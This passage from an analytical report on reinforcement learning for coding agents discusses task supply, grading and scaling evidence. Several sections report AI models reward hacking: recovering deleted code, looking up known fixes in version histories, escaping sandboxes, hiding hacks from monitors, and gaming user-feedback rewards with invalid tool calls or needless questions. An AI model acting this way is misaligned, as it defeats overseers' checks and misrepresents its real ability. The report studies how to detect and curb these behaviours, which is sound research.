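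The analysts also believe that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. These are estimates, not figures from the buyers. Many of the contracts were exclusive, so the public datasets probably understate what the largest developers have.

Tasks that experts write by hand cost far more than mined ones. Maintainers spent at least 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost at least $4,000 per task, or $40 million for 10,000 tasks. FrontierCode is a benchmark, and training tasks probably need less care, but writing ten times as many tasks by hand would still be much harder than generating them automatically.

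### Why harder tasks need more accurate graders

In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting the grader or the environment without doing the intended work. Suppose 1% of rollouts pass this way. On an easy task where another 50% pass legitimately, hacks make up about 2% of the rollouts that RL reinforces, but on a hard task where only another 1% pass legitimately, they make up half. A grader that is accurate enough for easy tasks may therefore be too inaccurate for hard ones.

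Sampling more attempts per task makes rare successes easier to find, but it also makes rare hacks easier to find. If each rollout has a 1% chance of being a hack, a group of 16 contains at least one about 15% of the time, and a group of 64 about 47% of the time. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) observed this effect in 325 RL runs, which trained two small models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. With more rollouts per problem, the models could sooner reach the point where at least half of their rollouts were hacks. A model's hacking rate before training poorly predicted when it would reach that point.

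The order of the problems mattered too. Starting with easy problems led to hacking earlier than many other orders did, possibly because it left the hard problems, which the model rarely solved honestly, until the end. Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict when hacking would take over, and used it to choose four better orders. In real training, these orders delayed the point at which hacking took over by an average of 97% compared with four standard orders.

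More training doesn't always increase hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that models trained on easier problems hacked less. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the hacking rate. This fits the arithmetic above, because honest solutions were common enough to compete with the hacks. But a developer can't train only on easy problems, because the model soon stops learning from them.

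Many of the tasks that models persistently fail to solve are also broken. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) used an agent to judge whether each task had clear instructions and tests that matched them. Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. Training on the tasks that passed this filter improved scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and left SWE-bench Verified about the same. A developer who adds rollouts to every unsolved task would waste many of them on tasks that no honest solution can pass.

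### How hacking distorts the training curve

Composer 2.5 found increasingly sophisticated ways around its synthetic tasks. In one feature-deletion task, it recovered part of the deleted code from a file that another tool had left behind. Cursor discovered these cases by using monitoring agents to examine the rollouts. The grader could not have caught them because the finished code passed the tests.

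Benchmark hacking can look like a real improvement in a model's ability. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe an RL run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. They became suspicious because other benchmarks did not show a similar jump. The model was exploiting the projects' version histories, which were still in the containers.

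The Qwen Team measured the effect more systematically by training a model with and without a monitor. The monitor checked each rollout's commands, file edits and network requests, and the training software penalised rollouts that took shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix. Another agent regularly searched recent rollouts for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

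| Result | No monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The run without a monitor had the higher pass rate by nearly eight points, so anyone comparing pass rates alone would have chosen it. But its share of clean passes fell sharply late in training while its pass rate stayed high. A curve of pass rate against compute would not have shown that fall.

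These figures probably overstate how much ability the unmonitored model had lost, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out anyway. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain, describes an automated audit at Cursor, which found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, or about 55 points of its 87.1% score. When Cursor hid the project histories and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

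Jain also found that newer Claude models depended more on such access. On SWE-bench Multilingual, at maximum effort, the restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.3 points, Opus 4.7's by 4.3 and Opus 4.8's by 9.1. GPT models generally lost less and showed no similar increase across versions, so more capable models don't inevitably hack more. The comparison can't show how much of the increase among Claude models RL caused, because successive models differ in many other ways.

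Habits learned from one faulty grader can spread to other tasks. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models in an environment with a loophole and then tested them on HumanEval. Qwen3-8B's hacking rate on HumanEval was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after RL. The rate for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model, rose from 4% before either stage to 41% after both. Removing a faulty environment halfway through a run may therefore not remove the behaviour models learned in it.

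### Hardening the graders

Developers increasingly use models to find loopholes before the model being trained exploits them. For SWE-1.7, Pan and colleagues ran automated tests on every task, discarded tasks the model would learn little from, and made others harder to hack. For SWE-2, Cognition repeatedly improved its graders using earlier checkpoints of the same model. This is sensible because an earlier checkpoint is likely to find many of the hacks that the next one would. Cognition hasn't reported how many loopholes it found or how many remained.

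In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) pit attempts to cheat the grader against attempts to repair it. They first audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a terminal. Given only the task description, leading models could hack 323 of them (16%). This rate is alarming because benchmarks usually get more human attention than training tasks.

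A more thorough grader takes more computation. At Xiaomi, Dong and colleagues had a grading agent inspect all the rollouts for a task together. It scored any that relied on a leaked answer zero and ranked the other passing solutions by quality. Suppose two of four rollouts pass, so that each has an advantage of +0.5, and the grader halves the credit for the worse one. The training software then scales both up to restore their original total, giving +0.67 and +0.33. Rollouts grew rapidly longer and scores became unstable without this rescaling. When it was included, the trained agent did better on DeepSWE late in training and took fewer turns.

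Grading one group took about 2,000 seconds with Claude Opus 5 and 600 with a grader that Xiaomi trained itself. At 600 seconds each, 128 groups take about 21 hours of grading, though many graders can work at once. Xiaomi still discards groups in which every rollout passes, so the method doesn't help with tasks that the model always solves.

A grader may also need to use the software it is judging. When the Qwen Team trained models to build websites, graders that only looked at code and screenshots rewarded longer and longer code. A grader that clicked through the pages in a browser led to higher test scores without the growth in length.

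The sandbox, the isolated environment in which a model runs, needs the same attention as the grader. While training SWE-2.1, Cognition regularly tested whether the model could escape its sandbox. The model found new weaknesses four times, even after the company had searched extensively for them. Anthropic has written that reducing reward hacking in RL becomes harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage bad behaviour. Deng and colleagues write that penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to hide its hacking, so a falling detection rate doesn't prove that the model is hacking less.

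### Learning from real users

Cursor also uses its customers' work as a source of tasks and feedback. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with it, and turns their reactions into rewards. It updates the weights and tests the new version on CursorBench and other evaluations. If nothing has become significantly worse, it releases that version and starts again. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the data comes from the model that Cursor is updating.

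In tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Response times also fell by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are small, though they could matter to a company with many users. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced these gains, so their results don't show whether repeating the cycle keeps helping.

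Users' reactions are as open to hacking as tests are. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

Another case was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, and the model learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user a question instead. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad one loses 1, and a question earns 0. Asking is then the better choice whenever an edit is more likely to be bad than good, even if the user's request was clear. Composer would have edited less and less if Cursor had not noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

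Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, and that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model. The argument depends on that condition, which was not met in either of these cases. Users still helped by bringing new tasks that Cursor didn't have to invent.

Most user messages contain little feedback. The Qwen Team labelled 535,737 exchanges between engineers at its company and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the users' messages were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Training on this feedback raised the score on one private benchmark by 13.3 points, but the team used fine-tuning methods, not RL. Feedback will also arrive more slowly as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor usually gets a reaction within an hour, but expects users to check on future agents only every few hours or less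 often.

### Whether tasks or compute will run out first

The argument that tasks will run short is strongest for human-made tasks. Automatic mining turns few code changes into usable tasks, most of those are small, and expert work is slow and expensive. Each improvement in the model also makes some existing tasks useless. A developer with ten times the compute but the same tasks will use much of the extra compute on tasks that every rollout passes, or on broken tasks that no honest solution can pass.

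The opposing view is that better models will supply the tasks and graders needed for further training. Robinson says that Cursor's researchers already use groups of agents to generate difficult problems, and that smaller models derived from Composer 2.5 serve as judges and reward models. Stronger models also seem to help with mining. In the installation test from *SWE-rebench V2*, a 480-billion-parameter model succeeded on its first attempt 26% of the time, compared with 17% for a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

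The second view is more convincing about the number of tasks than about the quality of grading. With feature deletion, a developer can create a hard task without a model that can solve it, so the supply of difficult tasks with good tests could grow a lot. But a stronger model finds more loopholes, and tests are a poor measure of how easy a design will be to maintain. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, concludes that checking an agent's behaviour is often a bigger obstacle than the agent's ability. The Qwen Team argues that no fixed grader stays effective as a model improves, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders.

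Building tasks and graders with models also uses compute, so the two limits are not really separate. A company might do best to spend part of a larger RL budget on installing more projects, attacking its own graders and inspecting rollouts. The best share is unknown, because nobody seems to have published an experiment that gives coding agents the same RL compute and varies only the number or quality of tasks across a wide range. Badertdinov and colleagues labelled common faults in their tasks but did not test how removing the faulty ones would affect training.

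## Whether RL adds solutions or concentrates on known ones

A task is useful for RL only if some attempts at it go better than others. Some researchers think this limits RL to making a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. If they are right, returns will diminish as the model comes to solve reliably the tasks it used to solve only occasionally, and further gains will require a better starting model.

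### The limit that repeated attempts would set

If the starting model solves one task in 10% of attempts and never solves another, its pass@1 over the two tasks is 5%. In 50 attempts, it has a 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, chance of solving the first task at least once, so its pass@50 over the two tasks is just under 50%.

RL can learn from the first task because about 65% of groups of ten rollouts contain a success. Training makes successes more common until the model solves the task nearly every time. On the second task, every rollout fails, so every advantage is 0 and further compute changes nothing. The pass@1 over the pair rises from 5% towards 50%, which is roughly what the starting model could already reach with 50 attempts. By the same argument, pass@1 on a whole benchmark after RL cannot exceed the starting model's pass@k at large k.

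The argument depends on what counts as never solving a task. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve every task, although top-p sampling can make a solution impossible by removing the least likely tokens. If the second task had a success rate of 0.01%, only about one in a thousand groups of ten attempts would contain a success. The model would hardly ever learn from the task during RL, and in a test with 50 attempts it would almost certainly fail them all, so the task would be recorded as unsolvable.

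### The evidence that started the dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models with the models they started from, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They tested Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and also tested two coding models and one that reads images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models solved as many problems and then more. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about nine points higher than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

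The coding results followed the same pattern. The paper lists the problems a 7-billion-parameter model could solve before and after RL, out of about 50 from LiveCodeBench, a programming-contest benchmark. The model could solve 23 before RL and 20 after. It gained one new problem but could no longer solve four of the original 23.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it as training went on. The table shows its results on 821 other problems from the same collection.

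| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, test problems | pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 on the test problems rose only three points, while pass@256 fell more than four. A model could guess a correct mathematics answer by luck in 256 attempts, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. The starting model had produced at least one sound solution to most of those problems.

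The same table weakens the sceptical view as an explanation for diminishing returns. Progress on the test problems had nearly stopped at 28%, about 40 points below the limit that the starting model's pass@256 would imply, so something other than that limit must have stopped it. Overfitting is a likely cause, since 450 steps at 128 problems per step are almost 29 passes through the training set.

Yue and colleagues ran only single-turn tests. They suggested that RL might get past the limit with larger-scale training or with agents that interact with an environment over many turns.

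### Longer training and harder problems

The best-known reply is that most RL runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, reported that prolonged training produced strategies that the starting model could not find even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) notes that this evidence came from tasks where the starting model did poorly, such as puzzles about letters drawn on a grid, and that large mixed training sets make it hard to tell why a new strategy appeared. It therefore used families of synthetic problems designed to require unfamiliar strategies, and staged RL training raised the model's pass rate to 100% on one family. This is good evidence that RL can teach a method the model did not effectively have, though a synthetic family with one consistent structure makes such a method unusually easy to learn.

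Prolonged training also has limits. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), extending one run with the same settings caused a sharp drop in performance on programming-contest problems. The team recovered by resetting the optimiser and the reference model, a copy that the trained model is penalised for drifting from. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains from *ProRL* shrank and performance stagnated or got worse. NVIDIA then increased the number of rollouts per problem.

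On easier problems, the sceptics seem to be right that RL concentrates on known solutions. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before RL and right after it. Given 64 attempts at each, the starting model solved all 29. Short RL runs mainly taught the model to format its answers, while sustained training also modestly improved its reasoning.

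*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a way to train a model on problems it never solves. A teacher gives the model small hints on problems just beyond its ability, and RL then makes the resulting successes reliable. After training, the model could solve more problems with repeated sampling. The hints avoid the zero in the worked example, but they also supply the new information, so the result doesn't show that RL alone would have found the solutions.

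### Why pass@256 can fall while a model is learning

A model can learn something new even as its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that most RL effort goes to problems where pass@256 has no room to rise. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)^256, or practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's attempts more alike and may hurt performance on other problems.

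The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model solved some problems that it had failed in all 256 attempts before training, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers updated the model only on problems with no successes in eight rollouts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. With no successes to reinforce, those updates can only have worked by making failed attempts less likely, and GRPO would have gotten no learning signal from the same rollouts.

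The saturation argument is slightly too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% will occasionally produce a success in eight rollouts, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so training on it can still help. But the experiment supports the main point that larger losses can hide gains in the total. Similarly, pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the chess experiments even as RL raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely.

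Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that the losses are unavoidable, and proves it for a simplified model. The model has a fixed set of strategies and picks one at random for each attempt. RL moves probability towards the strategies that succeed most often on average. Suppose strategy A solves only 70% of tasks and strategy B solves only the other 30%. If the model initially picks each half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@10 is 99.9%. If RL raises A's share to 90%, pass@1 rises to 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30%, or 66%, but pass@10 falls to 89.5% because the model now rarely picks B.

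If each strategy is the only way to solve some tasks, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one task. If the hardest tasks are the ones that lose, the curves cross like those of Yue and colleagues. The proof fails if one strategy is at least as good as the rest on every task. It also assumes that the odds of choosing A or B are the same for all tasks and that RL can't make either strategy work better. A coding agent reads the code before it decides what to do, so it can learn to use A on some tasks and B on others, and it can learn to carry out both better. Either would raise pass@1 without a matching loss. The theorem explains how the curves can cross, but much of its negative conclusion about RL depends on those assumptions.

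### Repeated attempts by software agents

Software agents have done better on these tests than the mathematics models, though the agents were given far fewer attempts per task. Golubev and colleagues measured pass@1 and pass@10 at every stage of training. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with eight attempts, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder model and 270 SWE-bench Verified tasks held out of SFT and RL. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a short RL stage in which the model wrote repairs without exploring the codebase over many turns. NVIDIA then tested the model in an ordinary agent harness. All scores below are on SWE-bench Verified.

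| Study | Stage | pass@1 | pass@k | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% | 10 |
| | After SFT | 20.5% | 43.0% | 10 |
| | After first RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 10 |
| | After second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 10 |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Original model | 31.9% | 46.7% | 8 |
| | After SFT | 35.2% | 51.1% | 8 |
| | After RL | 43.0% | 60.7% | 8 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Before RL stage | 49.8% | 64.2% | 4 |
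| | After RL stage | 50.8% | 65.0% | 4 |

In the first two studies, RL raised pass@k by about as much as pass@1. That rules out the simplest sceptical explanation, that RL only makes the agent repeat what it could already find in eight or ten attempts. But it is a weak test of the wider claim that RL concentrates on solutions the model could already find given many more attempts. If RL raises the success rate on a task from 2% to 20%, pass@10 rises from 18% to 89%, which looks like a new ability, while pass@200 rises only from 98% to 100%. In the results from Yue and colleagues, the curves for the base and RL-trained models crossed at tens or hundreds of attempts, so many of the RL-trained models would also have looked better than their base models at ten attempts.

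The choice of starting model for the comparison can also reverse the answer. After RL, Golubev and colleagues' agent solved 39.0% of tasks in one attempt, more than the original model solved in ten. But SFT had fixed many of the original model's formatting errors before RL began, and the model after SFT solved 43.0% in ten attempts. The final agent's single-attempt score was below even this low estimate of the limit.

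Golubev and colleagues report that progress levelled off at about 32%, then the score rose again in the second RL stage once they doubled the context and the turn limit, so the plateau was not a limit of the model. Part of the rise may come from the longer context at evaluation, since they tested the first-stage agent with the shorter one. On two sets of newer tasks, with about 40 tasks in each, the second stage made almost no difference to pass@1 and did not raise pass@10. For the second stage, they also cut the training pool to 2,028 tasks. Dropping the tasks the agent had never solved saved compute, but those were the tasks most likely to show whether RL could find something new.

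Cursor reports that both the average score and the best of K attempts rose throughout Composer 2's RL training, on held-out tasks and on CursorBench. It concludes that RL was improving the model's "effective coverage" of correct solutions, not just reweighting a fixed pool of them. But Cursor's discussion doesn't specify K, and unless K was in the hundreds, raising success rates from very low to moderate would produce the same curves. If the plotted score includes code quality as well as correctness, the best attempt's score could also rise without the agent solving any more tasks.

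Even so, Cursor's result differs from the steady decline in the mathematics experiments, and its training recipe may explain why. The mathematics models trained on the same problems 20 or more times, continuing long after they had learned to solve many of them. Cursor trains on each task once and shifts towards harder tasks later in the run, so it trains less on problems where pass@k has no room to rise. This recipe would also have caused less entropy collapse. Nobody has tested this explanation on software tasks by varying only the number of repetitions.

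Pass@k overstates how useful the original model is in practice, because users don't have the hidden tests that identify the successful attempt. When Mohsin and colleagues had each agent choose among its own eight attempts, the original model produced a correct repair for 46.7% of tasks but submitted one for only 33.5%. After RL, the agent solved 43.0% in a single attempt. RL was therefore valuable even if the original model could have produced every one of those repairs with enough attempts.

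### New solutions or fewer mistakes

Many gains on hard software tasks seem to come from the model finishing work it could already mostly do. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code with RL alone on 1,700 tasks at the data company Surge AI. Most of the original model's failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks were near misses. It built most of a feature but dropped a requirement, broke something that used to work, tested only the cases its code already handled, or relied on an unchecked assumption. The trained model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved.

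Whether that counts as a new solution depends partly on the definition, but it shows how RL can get past the zero in the worked example. Mehta and colleagues scored each rollout by the fraction of target checks it passed, with a score of zero if it broke existing behaviour. Suppose three rollouts pass 50%, 70% and 90% of the checks. None solves the task, but their advantages are −0.2, 0 and +0.2, so RL moves the model towards the best one. Partial credit has not always been enough. After RL, the agent that Mohsin and colleagues trained scored higher on DeepSWE's partial measures but still solved none of the tasks completely.

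Long tasks make the idea of a fixed pool of solutions even less useful. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row, and the model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the task about once in 1,250 attempts. If RL on shorter tasks raises the rate for each decision to 95%, the model will solve the long task 36% of the time. The starting model could already make each decision correctly, and a researcher could show with enough sampling that it could produce the whole solution, but no developer would have got that solution from it in practice. Real agents can undo some of their mistakes, which makes the numbers less extreme.

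Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, looked for this effect in a 7-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching a small set of documents. On questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the RL-trained agent's lead over the starting model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of the mathematics pattern. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 for the starting model. It solved five that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. This is suggestive, but differences of a few questions can easily be noise. On mathematics problems, which the RL had not covered, the same comparison gave three gained and three lost.

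Larger values of k also make results less reliable on the many software benchmarks that have weak tests. If a wrong patch passes in 1% of attempts, the task will count as solved within 256 attempts 92% of the time. Yue and colleagues considered coding tests reliable at large k because it is almost impossible to pass every unit test by guessing, which is a reasonable assumption for contest problems. Agents may also reach correct code partly by luck. *AgentLens* (2026) examined agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and classed 10.7% of the passing ones it annotated as lucky, because the agent had retried blindly, skipped checks or repeatedly broken what it had fixed. One pass in hundreds of attempts is therefore poor evidence that a model knows how to do a task.

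Developers already use pass@k to guess how much RL could improve a model. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA treat a higher pass@k as a sign of more room for improvement, and found that midtraining raised pass@3 on SWE-bench Pro from 41.5% to 45.4%. They take this as evidence that midtraining enabled the model to solve more problems and made it more reliable, but three attempts are too few to distinguish new abilities from better reliability.

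A large developer could afford a proper test. It could run the starting model 256 times on each of 500 tasks, which takes 128,000 rollouts and would cost about $70,000 at the $0.55 per task that Cursor lists for Composer 2.5. It could then take the tasks the model failed every time, check by hand that their graders accept a correct solution, and give both the starting model and the RL-trained one a fresh set of attempts. The starting model needs the second set because a task it solves 0.5% of the time has a 28% chance of going unsolved in all 256 of its first attempts.

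## What trends across released models show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could run that test on their own models, but outsiders have neither the starting models nor the figures for RL compute. They have to estimate the return to RL from published charts and the scores of successive releases. The best-known estimate, from late 2025, was that RL scales poorly and that RL compute would soon become too expensive to increase much further. Models have improved quickly since then, but outsiders can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from RL.

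### The 10,000-fold estimate

Extra compute can improve a reasoning model's answers in two ways. More RL before release can teach the model to think better, and more inference compute (the computation it uses while working on a request) lets it think for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the two using charts OpenAI published for o1 and o3. The charts plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against the logarithm of each kind of compute.

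| Change | Increase in compute | Score | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed for 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer thinking, o1 | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100-fold |
| More RL, o1 | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300-fold |
| More RL, o1 and o3 | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400-fold |

The last two columns follow from the scores, which are approximate. At o1's rate, gaining 60 points from RL would take 60/16.5, or about 3.6, tenfold increases in RL compute. Ord treats the RL line as half as steep as the inference line and rounds to four tenfold increases, or a 10,000-fold increase. As a general rule, he says multiplying RL compute by *x* helps as much as multiplying inference compute by √*x*, so ten times the RL compute helps as much as about three times the inference compute.

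Ord checked the rule against released models. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with roughly a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 likewise needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on SWE-bench and on a set of science questions. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence, because OpenAI hasn't said how much RL the model had, and Ord infers a tenfold increase from the pattern. This comparison is also his only evidence from software tasks.

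Ord argues that most of the early gains came from longer thinking. When Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, used as few tokens as its predecessor, it scored only slightly higher on AIME problems. Most of its advantage came from using about 30 times as many tokens. Those tokens add to the price of every request, unlike RL, which the developer pays for once.

### Why the first increases were cheap

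RL initially used very little compute compared with pretraining, so the first tenfold increases barely changed total training compute. In the table, pretraining is 1 unit of compute and the RL amounts are illustrative.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Growth in total from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
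| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Under the square-root rule, each row after the first brings the same gain as tripling the length of the model's reasoning. Raising RL compute from 0.01 to 0.1 times pretraining compute brings that gain with only 9% more total training compute, which Ord considers very worthwhile for a company with many users. Once RL compute matches pretraining compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, and later ones multiply it by nearly ten. He expected one or two more jumps from increasing RL compute by 10 or 100 times, after which scaling RL further would no longer be possible with relatively little extra compute.

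Each GPT generation used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last, and Ord also estimated how much RL would match one such jump. Earlier research, including a study of board games, suggested that a 100-fold increase in training is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. Squaring 1,000 gives a millionfold increase in RL, which he considers infeasible. This is the least reliable step, because squaring magnifies any error in the 1,000-fold figure. If the right figure were 300, the required increase in RL would be 90,000-fold.

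Even if the square-root rule is right, a large increase in RL compute can still be worthwhile. Going from 1 to 10 units of RL adds 9 units of compute. Getting the same gain from longer thinking would multiply inference compute by 3.2, adding 2.2 units for every unit already used to serve users' requests. More RL therefore uses less total compute if the model would otherwise use more than about 4.2 units of inference over its lifetime (9/2.16). For the next tenfold increase in RL, that threshold rises to about 42 units.

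### Objections to the comparison

The argument was partly an answer to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Josh You of Epoch AI. Hendrycks held that RL makes models much better with the same number of tokens. Josh You thought the growth in tokens was a one-off, and that later gains would come from more RL. The dispute is partly about what counts as a large gain. By the square-root rule, more RL still brings useful improvement at a fixed number of tokens, but each gain of about 15 points on AIME requires ten times as much RL compute.

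A more serious objection is that longer thinking can't replace RL if the model can't make use of the extra time. Suppose a version of Grok 4 from before nearly all its RL were allowed to think 100 times as long. The square-root rule implies that it would match a version with 10,000 times as much RL, but it almost certainly would not, because a model with little reasoning training soon stops benefiting from more tokens. The rule can only hold where both models can still benefit from extra thinking.

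Ord accepts that RL made much longer reasoning productive, and suggests that this may be its most important legacy. The remaining dispute is over how much of the gain to attribute to RL and how much to longer rollouts. If a model needs both to solve a task, neither produced the gain alone. Ord's warning about cost still holds, since users have to pay for the longer rollouts.

It is also unclear why RL should have the shallower slope. Ord notes that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pretraining, but a constant difference in efficiency only shifts a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis, without making it less steep. The slope would fall if RL became less efficient during training, for example because rollouts grew longer. If their length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total tokens rise with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute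 allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises linearly with the logarithm of steps would then have half the slope when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

If longer rollouts explain much of the poor scaling, developers can improve it by curbing unnecessary length. Cognition's cost penalties and length controls keep rollouts from growing unnecessarily, so its runs may scale better than o1's did. Scaling would still suffer on tasks that need longer rollouts. Nobody seems to have published scaling slopes for coding agents trained with and without such controls.

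### Higher scores from less work

Some recent agents outperform their predecessors while doing much less work on each task. For example, SWE-2 at medium effort beat SWE-1.7 on FrontierCode 1.1 with 58% fewer turns and at 81% lower cost. According to Cognition, SWE-1.7 averaged 127 steps per run, while SWE-2 averaged 53 at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at the maximum.

Longer thinking can't explain that improvement. Total cost fell to 19% and the number of turns to 42%, so the average turn cost about 45% as much. Cognition says the largest savings came from more focused exploration, because SWE-2 is better at judging which parts of a codebase matter. The company had drawn on user complaints that SWE-1.7 explored too much and overthought simple tasks.

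However, SWE-2 also started from Kimi K3, a much stronger model than the one behind SWE-1.7. If nothing else had changed, the square-root rule implies that reaching the same score at a fifth of the cost would take about 28 times as much RL. The better starting model may have provided most of that benefit. A fairer comparison is between SWE-2 and Kimi K3 itself, where Cognition reports that its RL raised scores across the whole range of costs. This is good evidence that RL can improve an agent without making it work longer, though the gains of roughly five points are much smaller than the gap between SWE-2 and SWE-1.7.

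OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar pattern outside programming, on the computer-use benchmark OSWorld 2.0. Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These times are simulated, and faster serving could shorten them without any reduction in compute. They still show that the newer model can score higher without making users wait longer.

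### Thinking for longer than in training

Other models improve when they get far more compute per task than they had in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, calls this "compute extrapolation". A model trained to reason for up to 100,000 tokens may stop improving beyond that length, or may still be improving at a million. Tillman thinks early reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 stopped improving beyond their training length, and that companies began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains.

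A few unusually long rollouts shouldn't count as the training limit, because a model learns little from them. Tillman therefore sets the limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use no more than N. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope, *p*, compares performance beyond N with what the earlier trend would predict:

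performance = f(N) + *p* × (f(C) − f(N))

Here C is the compute used on the task and f is the curve fitted below N. Suppose a coding agent scores 50% at N, and its earlier trend predicts 80% at 100N. If it actually scores 65%, *p* is 0.5. An agent that gained nothing from the extra compute would have a *p* of 0.

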